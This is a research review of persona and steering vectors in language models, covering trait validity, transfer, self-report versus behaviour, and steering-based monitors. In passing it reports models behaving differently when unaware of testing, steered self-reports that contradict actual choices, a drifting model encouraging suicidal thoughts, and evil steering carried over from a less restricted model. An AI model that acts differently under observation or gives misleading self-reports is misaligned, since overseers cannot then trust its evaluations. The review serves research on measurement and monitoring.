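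*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, improved Qwen3.5-0.8B's performance in mathematics by editing its parameters without training it. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, built a direction from them, and used it to edit the parameters. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along that fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation.

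The edit was useful because the model solved more problems. That would be true even if the direction represented more than repetition, or if other directions would have worked too. Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the small model's own output, so the studied model may not always need to write its own examples, at least when the goal is control.

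This reply works when the user only wants the measured result, but not when the name of the vector is part of the claim. Someone who asks for Kantian advice and gets general moral reasoning hasn't received what they asked for, however well the vector steers. Similarly, a researcher can't use the projection to tell whether a model is exaggerating or being sarcastic if the vector is made up mostly of what the two traits share, because it would respond to both.

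Xu and Sun mention a case where the mistake could be serious. To see how a model would behave with real users, researchers have used a vector that suppresses its awareness of being tested. If the vector also made the model less careful in general, the steered model might behave badly in the test even though the unsteered one would behave well with real users.

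## Whether the effect carries over to other tasks and measurements

A researcher who builds a hyperbole vector from short answers about umbrellas and libraries usually tests it on more short answers. But someone may want to use it to write exaggerated emails or to spot exaggeration in a long conversation, which assumes that the vector still represents exaggeration in those settings. Researchers have tested vectors for hyperbole and other traits by changing the writing task, the way they measure the trait, the surrounding prompt and the stage of the model's training. The vectors worked better after some changes than after others.

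### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues took their writing styles from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails for users with fixed preferences. Each kind of source text has its own user. For example, the user who wants emails based on tweets about research papers prefers sarcasm, hyperbole, an informal tone and the third person. The test used 25 texts from each of nine sources, for a total of 125 summaries and 100 emails.

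The paper reports 36 vectors, but its appendix defines 39 traits and its table of tasks lists only 35. The table has four preferences for each of its nine sources except encyclopedia articles, which have three, so it probably leaves one out. The missing one is probably bullet points, which appear in the results and would bring the total to 36. The other three traits in the appendix (semicolons, an opening film reference and an epithet as a sign-off) were probably never tested.

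The researchers first steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the short questions from the extraction step. They had tuned each vector's layer and coefficient on questions from the same set, so this was the most favourable test. Even so, some vectors hardly produced their trait, which happened more with Llama, and others made the text incoherent, which happened more with Qwen.

Six styles were among the ten best in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six others were among the ten worst in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, question-and-answer structure, the third person and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the successful styles resemble how models usually write and affect the whole answer, while a style like rhyme mostly affects the ends of lines. The second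 part of this explanation doesn't fit every case, because capitals worked well but affect only a few words, and screenplays worked poorly although the format affects the whole answer.

Hyperbole is in neither group, although it had the largest gain in both models that Zeng and colleagues surveyed. The two studies used different models, descriptions and measures of success, so a trait's rank in one may not hold in the other.

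Trait expression changed considerably when the models wrote summaries and emails, and more styles weakened in summaries than in emails. Headers and the second person transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style did much better than on the short questions. The researchers suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so a strong style may be unnatural there.

However, the judge changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so a style could appear weaker because the second judge was stricter. PLUME also assigns different styles to summaries and emails, so the greater losses in summaries could come from the styles themselves. In addition, the coefficients were still those tuned on short questions. Testing every vector on both tasks with one judge would separate these explanations.

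### Four preferences at once

PLUME's users have several preferences each, so Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors. One method first removes any overlap between the vectors, another adds them at different layers, and a third averages them after applying their tuned coefficients. The last method rescales each vector to length 1 and uses one coefficient for their average:

*h*′ = *h* + α · (1/*n*) Σ *v*ⱼ/‖*v*ⱼ‖

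Here *n* is the number of traits and ‖*v*ⱼ‖ is the length of vector *j*. The next table gives the results for pairs of traits on the short questions. "Change" shows how the average trait score differs from the score when steering for one trait at a time.

| Method | Qwen: trait score | Change | Coherence | Llama: trait score | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
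| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned average | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Length 1, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Length 1, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits. The first three also produced text that scored well below 75 for coherence, the minimum the researchers had required during tuning. These three methods overlap, because the first and third are the same as the second whenever two traits have different tuned layers.

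Rescaling kept the text coherent, perhaps partly because it steers less strongly. Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the average length of the original vectors. With two traits, each contributes a push of about one average vector length, but with four, each contributes only half that. If the vectors are perpendicular, the total push falls from about 1.4 average lengths to 1. This could explain why, on summaries and emails, coherence rose and trait expression fell as the researchers added traits. They similarly concluded that α probably has to grow with the number of traits.

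Once the number of preferences reached four, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. The interference that Zeng and colleagues saw between pairs of traits is therefore a practical problem for personalised writing, because users seldom have just one preference.

### Answering and marking school questions

Wu and Henriksson used persona vectors to steer Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits, including evil, humour and impoliteness, while the models answered ten school questions for grades 8 to 10. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and Wu and Henriksson rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1.

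The effect depended heavily on the subject. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards a trait changed the marks by an average of 0.261 in English and 0.070 in science. In Qwen3-32B, the changes were 0.105 and 0.010. Answers about how substances cross a cell membrane hardly changed, while literary analysis was especially sensitive to steering. An English answer leaves the model free to choose its evidence and argument, so steering can affect more of the answer. Some steered answers contradicted themselves or included invented evidence.

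These marks measure the quality of the answers, not the trait. Steering with the humour vector lowered Qwen3-4B's marks by 0.420, but that drop doesn't show whether the answers were funny. A second experiment tests more directly whether the vectors kept their meaning. The steered models marked 4,500 answers written by all three models. Their output was a mark, so they could not get a high trait score by joking or insulting someone.

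In all three models, steering towards evil or impoliteness made the marking harsher, and steering towards good or optimism made it more lenient. So vectors built from ordinary chat answers also shifted a numerical judgement in the direction their names suggest. The average shift was at most 0.030 in the two Qwen models, but it reached 0.233 in gpt-oss-20b when the researchers steered away from evil.

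A small average effect can hide much larger effects on individual questions. The average shifts caused by the 14 steered versions of Qwen3-4B spanned 0.338 on an essay question about censorship, compared with 0.021 on the cell-membrane question. The pattern also doesn't show that the model marked as an evil person would, because a vector for general negativity could lower marks in the same way. The specificity problem from the previous section therefore remains.

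### What a model reports and what it does

A judge can detect hyperbole by reading a model's text, because writing exaggerated sentences is the behaviour being measured. A model's description of itself is not enough to judge boldness, because the model can call itself bold and then choose cautiously. A judge who reads only that description could conclude that a vector changed the model's behaviour when it changed only what the model says about itself.

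*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tests self-report and behaviour with the same vectors, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measures behaviour with two games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, how far to pump up a balloon. In both games, going further can bring more reward but increases the risk of a loss. The paper measures self-report with a Big Five questionnaire and DOSPERT, which asks directly about willingness to do risky things.

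They compared nine ways of building a direction, in four families. Two used instructions about a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Two contrasted game situations in which the model chose more cards or pumps with ones in which it chose fewer, and used no written trait. Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, one of them in a simplified version of the persona-vector procedure. The last two used Big Five profiles that don't mention risk.

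For each direction, the researchers steered the model towards risk and away from it, then divided the difference between the two results by the standard deviation of the same difference across eight random directions. They counted an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average and had the intended sign.

| Source of the direction | Median effect on game choices | Median effect on self-report |
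|---|---|---|
| Instructions about a game | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods in the last two rows passed the threshold for self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. For game choices, they passed in none of 40. Stronger steering, up to eight times the main dose, didn't change this. The persona-vector version used no filter and only one answer to each prompt, so the full procedure might do somewhat better. But four other methods based on descriptions failed in the same way, so the missing filter probably doesn't explain the whole result.

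Directions built from instructions about a game seemed to affect both measures, but much of the apparent boldness came from a push towards larger numbers. Following an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" means choosing a large number as well as taking a risk. The researchers built 12 directions for surface features, such as large quantities and task wording, and removed these from the steering vectors. The directions from instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on game choices, compared with 74% for directions from the model's own choices.

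When the researchers built directions from the model's own choices in one game and tested them on the other, only 7% of the effect carried over. Even a huge effect on the number of cards is therefore weak evidence that a direction will affect play in the balloon game, and "risk-taking" would be too broad a name for such a direction.

The directions that changed the model's self-reports were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its choices, so the researchers could combine one of each with opposite signs. The model then reported more risk-taking while making safer choices, or the reverse, in 77.4% of cases, compared with 8.5% when the signs matched. Asking such a model about its attitude to risk would give a misleading answer.

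The risk-taking paper covers one trait and tests it in games with single decisions, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that makes a series of decisions with real tools may behave differently. Training may also connect a model's choices with its self-descriptions. The paper cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

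Frising and Balcells' Big Five directions steered the model reliably in the fixed-option task, but that task was also a kind of self-report. They gave Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five indicating extraversion and five indicating the opposite, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Its choices changed with the steering strength, though in sudden steps. Half the statements came from the questionnaire on which the directions were based, so the test was fairly close to the original material.

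### When the prompt already describes a character

Frising and Balcells also report that extra context in the prompt can easily override their steering. This matters because many applications give the model a persona in the system prompt. If that prompt describes a stern librarian, for example, adding a cheerfulness vector might not make the assistant cheerful.

This method may be unusually easy to override because it adds the vector only at the last token of the input, whereas the character description remains available to the model throughout the answer. The vector might be harder to override in studies that add it at each step of generation, but I wouldn't assume so without a test.

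Giving the model a persona can also change the direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts trait vectors from a model in its usual role as an assistant, then again while prompts give it other personas. The vectors for a trait such as assertiveness differ between personas, and these differences accompany changes in how well the vectors steer and detect the trait. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that role.

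For hyperbole, this would mean that a pirate's and an assistant's exaggeration might lie along different directions. A vector extracted from the assistant could give a wildly exaggerating pirate a fairly low hyperbole score. Whether the difference is large enough to matter probably depends on the trait and the persona, so a monitor for a role-playing application needs to be tested in that application.

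### From pretraining to the finished assistant

Training changes a model far more than a system prompt does, so it is a harder test of whether an old vector still works. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Steering with the first three already worked after about 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but humour had barely emerged by the end.

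The activations in this model change considerably in size during training, so a fixed coefficient would mean a different push at each checkpoint. The researchers therefore used

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · μ · *v*/‖*v*‖

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they were steering. With *c* = 0.1, for example, the push is always a tenth of that length.

Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished model, although vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The finished model had gone through three further stages of training, in which it learned from example answers, from comparisons between better and worse answers, and from problems with checkable solutions. The steering effect weakened most in the second stage, particularly for evil and sycophancy. In the first stage, it weakened only for impoliteness.

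The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far higher than for two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the vectors still point in clearly different directions. The researchers conclude that pretraining forms the persona and later training only changes how strongly it appears. Steering alone can't establish this, since different vectors can have the same effect. If an early vector steers the finished model, that shows the model still responds to the vector, but it may not show that the model uses the same direction when it flatters someone without being steered.

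Answers with the same trait label also changed in content across checkpoints. A judge sorted the evil answers at each checkpoint by motive and found more sadism as pretraining began to shape the trait. Among the sycophantic answers, evasive ones became less common. In a second model, Apertus-8B, sadism again increased, but evasiveness did not decline. Transfer was also weaker in Apertus, where most early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished model.

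The same study used three kinds of text: its usual descriptions of a character called Alex, dialogue between Alex and another person, and narration of events in Alex's life. The table shows how many points each vector for evil added to the judge's score. Without steering, the score was below 2 in every format.

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
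|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The format of the test mattered more than the source of the vector. Every vector, including the one from narration, worked best on dialogue and worst on narration. The dialogue vector's effect on narration was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Testing the same vectors only on dialogue would have shown roughly three times the effect of testing them only on narration.

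The effects of the vectors also varied widely around the averages. The mean increase of 11.2 points, from a starting score of 1.5, has a standard deviation of 26.5, so a minority of answers became very evil and most hardly changed.

### Reading a direction and removing it

Neither successful steering nor a high projection establishes that a model relies on a direction in ordinary use. A researcher can test this by removing the direction and seeing what changes. For a vector *v* of length 1, removal means

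*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

In the first toy example, the hyperbole vector was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 1) had a projection of 2 onto it. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. If the model still exaggerates just as much after this subtraction, it didn't need that direction to exaggerate.

Work on truth probes shows why the test is necessary. A truth probe is a direction that separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such probes to investigate whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. When a model playing Aristotle claims that the Sun orbits the Earth, the probe could classify the claim as false, which would suggest that only the output had changed, or as true, which would suggest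 that the model's representation had changed too.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, added the removal step. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families answered as a European scholar in 1500. They accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the probe readings also shifted towards "true". The paper concludes that the answers don't go through what the probes measure, although the two shifts alone could suggest that the persona changed what the models represented as true and that this changed their answers.

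But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. A second probe, which read the activations at the position of the answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So a direction can correlate strongly with an answer while contributing little to it. Ghosh, who reported these results in a forum post, is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

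Removing a direction can also mislead, because a model may carry the same information along several directions, so removing one makes little difference even if the model uses it. In the risk-taking paper, the researchers removed what the risk-taker steering vectors shared with the other self-report families. When they did this for one family at a time, 72% of the effect on self-report remained, but only 7% remained when they did it for all the families together.

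Removal experiments can also overstate how much steering depends on the removed directions. In the same study, removing the 12 surface directions from the model's activations, and not just from the vectors, eliminated steering on the questionnaires, while removing 12 random directions left it intact. But removing the surface directions also changed the model's unsteered answers, so it may simply have damaged the model's ability to choose a number on a questionnaire. Researchers therefore need to test what else the removal impairs.

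### Behaviour that nobody requested

People who monitor a model usually want to detect a trait when no instruction asks for it, but a persona vector is computed from answers given under instructions. A projection that separates instructed hyperbole from instructed restraint may partly reflect the instructions, which influence the activations throughout the answer, so part of the signal could disappear without them.

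The Assistant Axis was derived partly from instructed roles, but it also detected drift in conversations where nobody had assigned the model a role, which is some promising evidence that the effect carries over. In one such conversation described in *The Assistant Axis*, the drift ended with the model encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping the activations along the axis mitigated this.

The axis is much broader than a trait vector, though. A vector for sycophancy has to identify one behaviour among many that might accompany such drift. The usual validation doesn't test this either. Karny and colleagues, for instance, checked their projections against chatbot instructions of increasing strength, so the chatbot was still being told to show the trait.

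In the risk-taking results, the directions from trait descriptions are nearly perpendicular to those from the model's own choices, which it made without being told to take risks. A monitor based on a description might therefore miss a model that had become reckless in its decisions. It might still catch one, because readings along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together if the activations vary that way. The own-choice directions also contrast different game situations, so they may represent how attractive a bet looks rather than how bold the model is.

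Subbiah and colleagues give a similar warning based on their work on summaries and emails. They expect these vectors to be unreliable for detecting traits in training data or user messages when the text differs much from the extraction questions. This is a reasonable inference about detection from experiments that measured steering.

A direct test for hyperbole would have the model answer ordinary questions with no instruction about style. A judge would score each answer for exaggeration, and the researcher would check whether the more exaggerated answers had higher projections. Finding enough exaggerated answers would be difficult, because a model that rarely exaggerates by default might give only a handful in a thousand. These could come mostly from questions about exciting subjects, so the researcher would also have to compare answers to the same question.

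## What evidence a claim about scope needs

A researcher who steers a model with the hyperbole vector might report that the vector "controls hyperbole". That could mean several things, each of which needs a different test. It could mean only that the judge's score rose, or also that the vector raises exaggeration more than enthusiasm, does so in emails as well as short answers, and produces text that readers would call hyperbole.

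| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the judge's trait score | The same questions without steering | The scores are about the same |
| The vector does more than any push of that size | Random vectors of equal length | Random vectors change the score as much |
| The vector works beyond its own questions | New tasks, scored by the same judge | The effect shrinks or disappears |
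| The vector moves the named trait more than its neighbours | A vector built the same way for a competing trait | Both vectors raise the trait alike |
| The projection detects the trait | Answers written without a trait instruction, with independent labels | The projection doesn't follow the labels |
| The vector covers what people mean by the word | An expert definition and human ratings | People don't recognise the trait |
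| Steering is worth using instead of a prompt | A well-written instruction for the same trait | The instruction works better and does less damage |

Evidence for the claim in one row doesn't establish the claims in the others. A projection may detect exaggeration well even if adding the vector has no effect, and a vector that steers exaggeration on every task may raise enthusiasm as much as it raises exaggeration.

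A single random vector is a weak control for the hyperbole vector, because it may happen to be unusually harmless. With 19 random vectors, a hyperbole vector that was no better than random would beat them all only one time in 20. Vectors with random entries are also fairly easy to beat, since they mostly miss the directions along which a model's activations normally vary. For a harder control, the researcher can mix the exaggerated and measured answers, split them at random into two groups, subtract one group's average activations from the other's, and rescale the result to the length of the hyperbole vector.

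### Construct validity

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, because they couldn't observe attributes such as anxiety directly and had to infer them from answers and behaviour. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that the construct accounts for people's scores on it.

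In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the researcher only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition instead. The researcher then needs other evidence, such as a correlation with friends' ratings of tenseness and no correlation with career aims. Similarly, a researcher can report that a judge's score rose by 40 points without having a theory of hyperbole, but needs more evidence to call the change "hyperbole", because enthusiasm might explain the same rise.

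Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network has to be explicit enough for others to reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. The two readings of sycophancy create the same difficulty, so a claim about a sycophancy vector should include the trait description.

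Cronbach and Meehl also argue that researchers validate particular inferences from a test, and should estimate how far each one holds instead of calling the test valid or invalid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the definition of creativity excludes. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a relevant problem-solving task, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36% (0.60 squared). The relevant share then probably lies between 36% and 84%.

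A failed prediction is ambiguous too, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. If steering with a hyperbole vector doesn't make emails more hyperbolic, the vector may represent something else, the model may have no single direction for hyperbole, or the coefficient may be too high. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to change the theory after a failed prediction, but only if new data then support the change.

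### Agreement with like measures and divergence from unlike ones

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

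They needed several methods because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. In one older study they re-examined, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings may mostly have reflected whether a child made a good impression, which psychologists call a halo effect.

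Suppose a language-model judge and a group of people each score the same answers for hyperbole and enthusiasm. The judge's hyperbole scores correlate at 0.60 with people's hyperbole scores, but also at 0.55 with people's enthusiasm scores and at 0.70 with the judge's own enthusiasm scores. The judge has barely distinguished the two traits, and a researcher could not tell this from the first correlation alone.

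### The judge problem

A judge can make the same mistake as the prompt writer, as in the earlier case of hyperbole misread as enthusiasm, and so can a second judge using the same rubric. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different methods as validity. Agreement between two language models using the same rubric is much closer to reliability.

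Cronbach and Meehl warn against assuming that the standard used to check a test is better than the test itself. They imagine checking a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test score. A judge's score is likewise a fallible measurement of the trait.

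A researcher can make the check more independent by showing people a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and asking which exaggerates more. The raters should see neither the rubric nor the labels. Asking them separately about enthusiasm would show whether they distinguish it from exaggeration. Raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any measure can match their ratings. If the reliability of their average rating is 0.64, even a perfect measure can correlate with it at no more than √0.64, or 0.80.

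Editing answers is a direct way to test the judge. Adding two overstatements to a restrained answer should raise its hyperbole score, but adding a warm greeting and three exclamation marks should not. Xu and Sun tested their main judge with designed perturbations before relying on its scores for ethical frameworks.

An imperfect judge can be a useful starting point. Cronbach and Meehl point out that early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold. Thermometers later became the better standard because their readings were more consistent and fitted more physical laws. A hyperbole projection could likewise become a better measure than the judge, but only if it predicts things other than the judge's scores.

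### The Validity Card

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting format for this kind of evidence, called the Validity Card. The card is meant for social scientists who compute measures from text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), for example by treating the distance between two papers as "novelty". A persona-vector projection raises the same problem because it is also a geometric quantity with an everyday name. The last column of the table adapts the card to hyperbole.

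| Part of the card | What to report | For a hyperbole projection |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Agreement when small choices change | Reworded descriptions and nearby layers |
| Convergent validity | Correlation with an independent measure | Ratings by people who haven't seen the rubric |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | How well other features predict the score, and what the score adds to them | Topic, length, punctuation and enthusiasm |
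| Known groups (optional) | The difference between clear high and low cases | Tall tales and encyclopedia entries |
| Prediction | The relation to an outside outcome | Whether readers discount the answer's claims |

Li and colleagues treat stability and the discriminant and incremental tests as the minimum evidence. They tried these on a measure of gratitude in short comments that people had labelled for emotion. Eight versions of the measure agreed well, with an agreement coefficient of 0.85 out of 1, but topic features alone explained 78% of the variation in the score. The score still added some information to the topic and style features, raising the chance of ranking a grateful comment above another comment from 96.6% to 98.3%.

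The 78% is hard to interpret because the topic features came from the words in each comment, and some of those words also express the trait. "Thanks" is the most obvious sign of gratitude, and superlatives can be a sign of hyperbole. A researcher should therefore decide before the test which features belong to the trait and which are distractions.

Li and colleagues also audited 17 papers on computational measures of social concepts. Eleven gave rigorous evidence of reliability, one gave it for convergent validity, and none gave it for discriminant validity. Researchers seem to check most often whether a measure is consistent and least often whether it measures something else. The card covers only reading a trait, so a report on steering would also need the random vectors, the competing vector and a measure of damage to the text.

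### Comparing steering with a prompt

The obvious alternative to steering is a written instruction, and comparing the two also shows whether the model can produce the trait at all. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering methods on 500 concepts per task in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, but it steered poorly.

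Some of the detection examples were made hard by using a word related to the concept in a different sense, which tests whether a detector responds to the meaning or only to the word. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples under an instruction to include the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negative ones. A detector could therefore perform better by telling the two models' writing apart, and the results don't establish that it would find a concept nobody had requested.

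Benchmark rankings also depend on how well researchers set up each method. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders performed poorly at both tasks. *Steering LLMs?* later used a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoders' features, and reported steering scores close to those of one fine-tuning method.

Yang and colleagues released a broader evaluation suite, SteerScope, in October 2026. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in the same two Gemma models. Its 15 measures consist of one for the target concept, eleven for side effects, one for transfer to other languages and two for dependence on the training data. The side effects include changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. SteerScope combines them as

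side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on each measure / range of that measure)

A-PSR, which adjusts a learned direction to each activation and steers at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 in Gemma-2-9B. Its side effect was 0.12, meaning the eleven measures lost an average of 12% of their ranges. That average could come from a small loss on every measure, or from a loss of about two-thirds of the range on two measures and none on the other nine, so the individual results matter too. The earlier comparison in which steering failed to beat prompting overall used this combined measure.

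The next table gives results for five methods in Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the result for English requests, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column combines them.

| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
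| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 43% |

The mean difference, the calculation behind persona vectors, had the same effect on the concept in the other languages, but it did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency there. Scores for the concept alone would have suggested that the vector transferred perfectly.

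Steering still has some advantages. A researcher can adjust its strength continuously, and A-PSR reached higher expression than the prompt did. Weak steering also improved some side-effect measures. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that the concepts were linked and the vector wasn't simply acting as noise.

SteerScope took its concepts from the same source as AxBench, and most of them are narrower than character traits. Bas and Novak found that steering and prompting scored about equally on personality traits, though steering damaged the text more. Steering and prompting therefore need to be compared separately for hyperbole.

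### The 53-trait survey as a worked case

The survey by Zeng and colleagues is a useful case for these tests because it is broad and open about its limits.

| Claim | Evidence in the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the judge's score | Unsteered baselines | Supported for many traits |
| More than any push of that size | No random or shuffled-label vectors | Untested |
| Beyond its own questions | Single answers to one set of questions per trait | Untested |
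| More than neighbouring traits | Pairs of vectors added together, but no competing-vector test | Untested |
| Detects the trait | Steering only | Untested |
| Covers what people mean | A second judge for three traits, one psychologist | Weak support |

The basic claim about steering still holds. Hyperbole rose by more than 40 points in both models, and steering with a random vector seems unlikely to produce that much exaggeration. The claim is less certain for hallucination, even though the gain in Qwen3-8B was also large, because any strong disturbance could make a model state falsehoods. A comparison with random vectors would be especially informative for this trait.

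The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models tested, so Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores followed similar curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. This supports using the judge to track trends in those traits, but it doesn't test whether gpt-oss-20b favours its own answers.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that Chen and colleagues had checked GPT-4.1-mini against human ratings. Such indirect agreement can be weak. If one judge correlates at 0.8 with a second, and the second at 0.8 with people, the first could correlate with people at as little as 0.28. Also, none of the three traits was desirable, while the "natural" label mostly concerns desirable traits and depends on whether the judge's average score reaches 70.

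The overlap between the six natural clinician traits and the seven that the psychologist called desirable would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 tries, so it is probably not a coincidence. But a halo effect could also produce it, if the judge gave any kind and sensible answer high marks for every good quality. The psychologist assessed which traits were desirable, not whether the models' answers showed them. Having several clinicians rate the answers would test the claim much better.

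Zeng and colleagues also conclude that the defaults follow the norms of the models' training. That fits the results, but they tested only two finished models. Comparing each model before and after the relevant training would give more direct evidence.

To test the trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, researchers took a vector from a less restricted version of the model and added it to the original. The average score was 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. This supports the limited claim that a model can refuse to supply examples and still respond to a vector taken from another model. As the researchers acknowledge, the result doesn't identify a unique direction for harmfulness.

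The survey shows how one judge scored two models under particular settings. These scores are good evidence about which traits to study next, but they don't establish that the hyperbole vector is specific to hyperbole or that projecting activations onto it would detect exaggeration in ordinary use.

### When less evidence is enough

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Zeng and colleagues use their low-compute screen only to choose which traits get a full test, so most mistakes just waste some computing time. A researcher looking for promising layers or descriptions can likewise start with an unsteered baseline and read a few dozen answers.

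The shop that wants exaggerated advertisements does not need the competing vector. It should test the hyperbole vector on real advertisements, check that the output is readable, and compare it with what a prompt produces.

Cronbach and Meehl would restrict an unpublished test to research until there is some evidence that it is valid. Even then, they accept weak results only as suggestions for other evidence to confirm. This caution matters in monitoring, where a projection might flag 90% of sycophantic replies and 5% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 replies are sycophantic, it flags 90 of them and 495 harmless replies, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. This greatly helps a person who reads the flagged replies, because sycophancy is about 15 times as common among them as in the full set. But a system that blocked every flagged reply would block the 495 harmless replies along with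 the 90 sycophantic ones.
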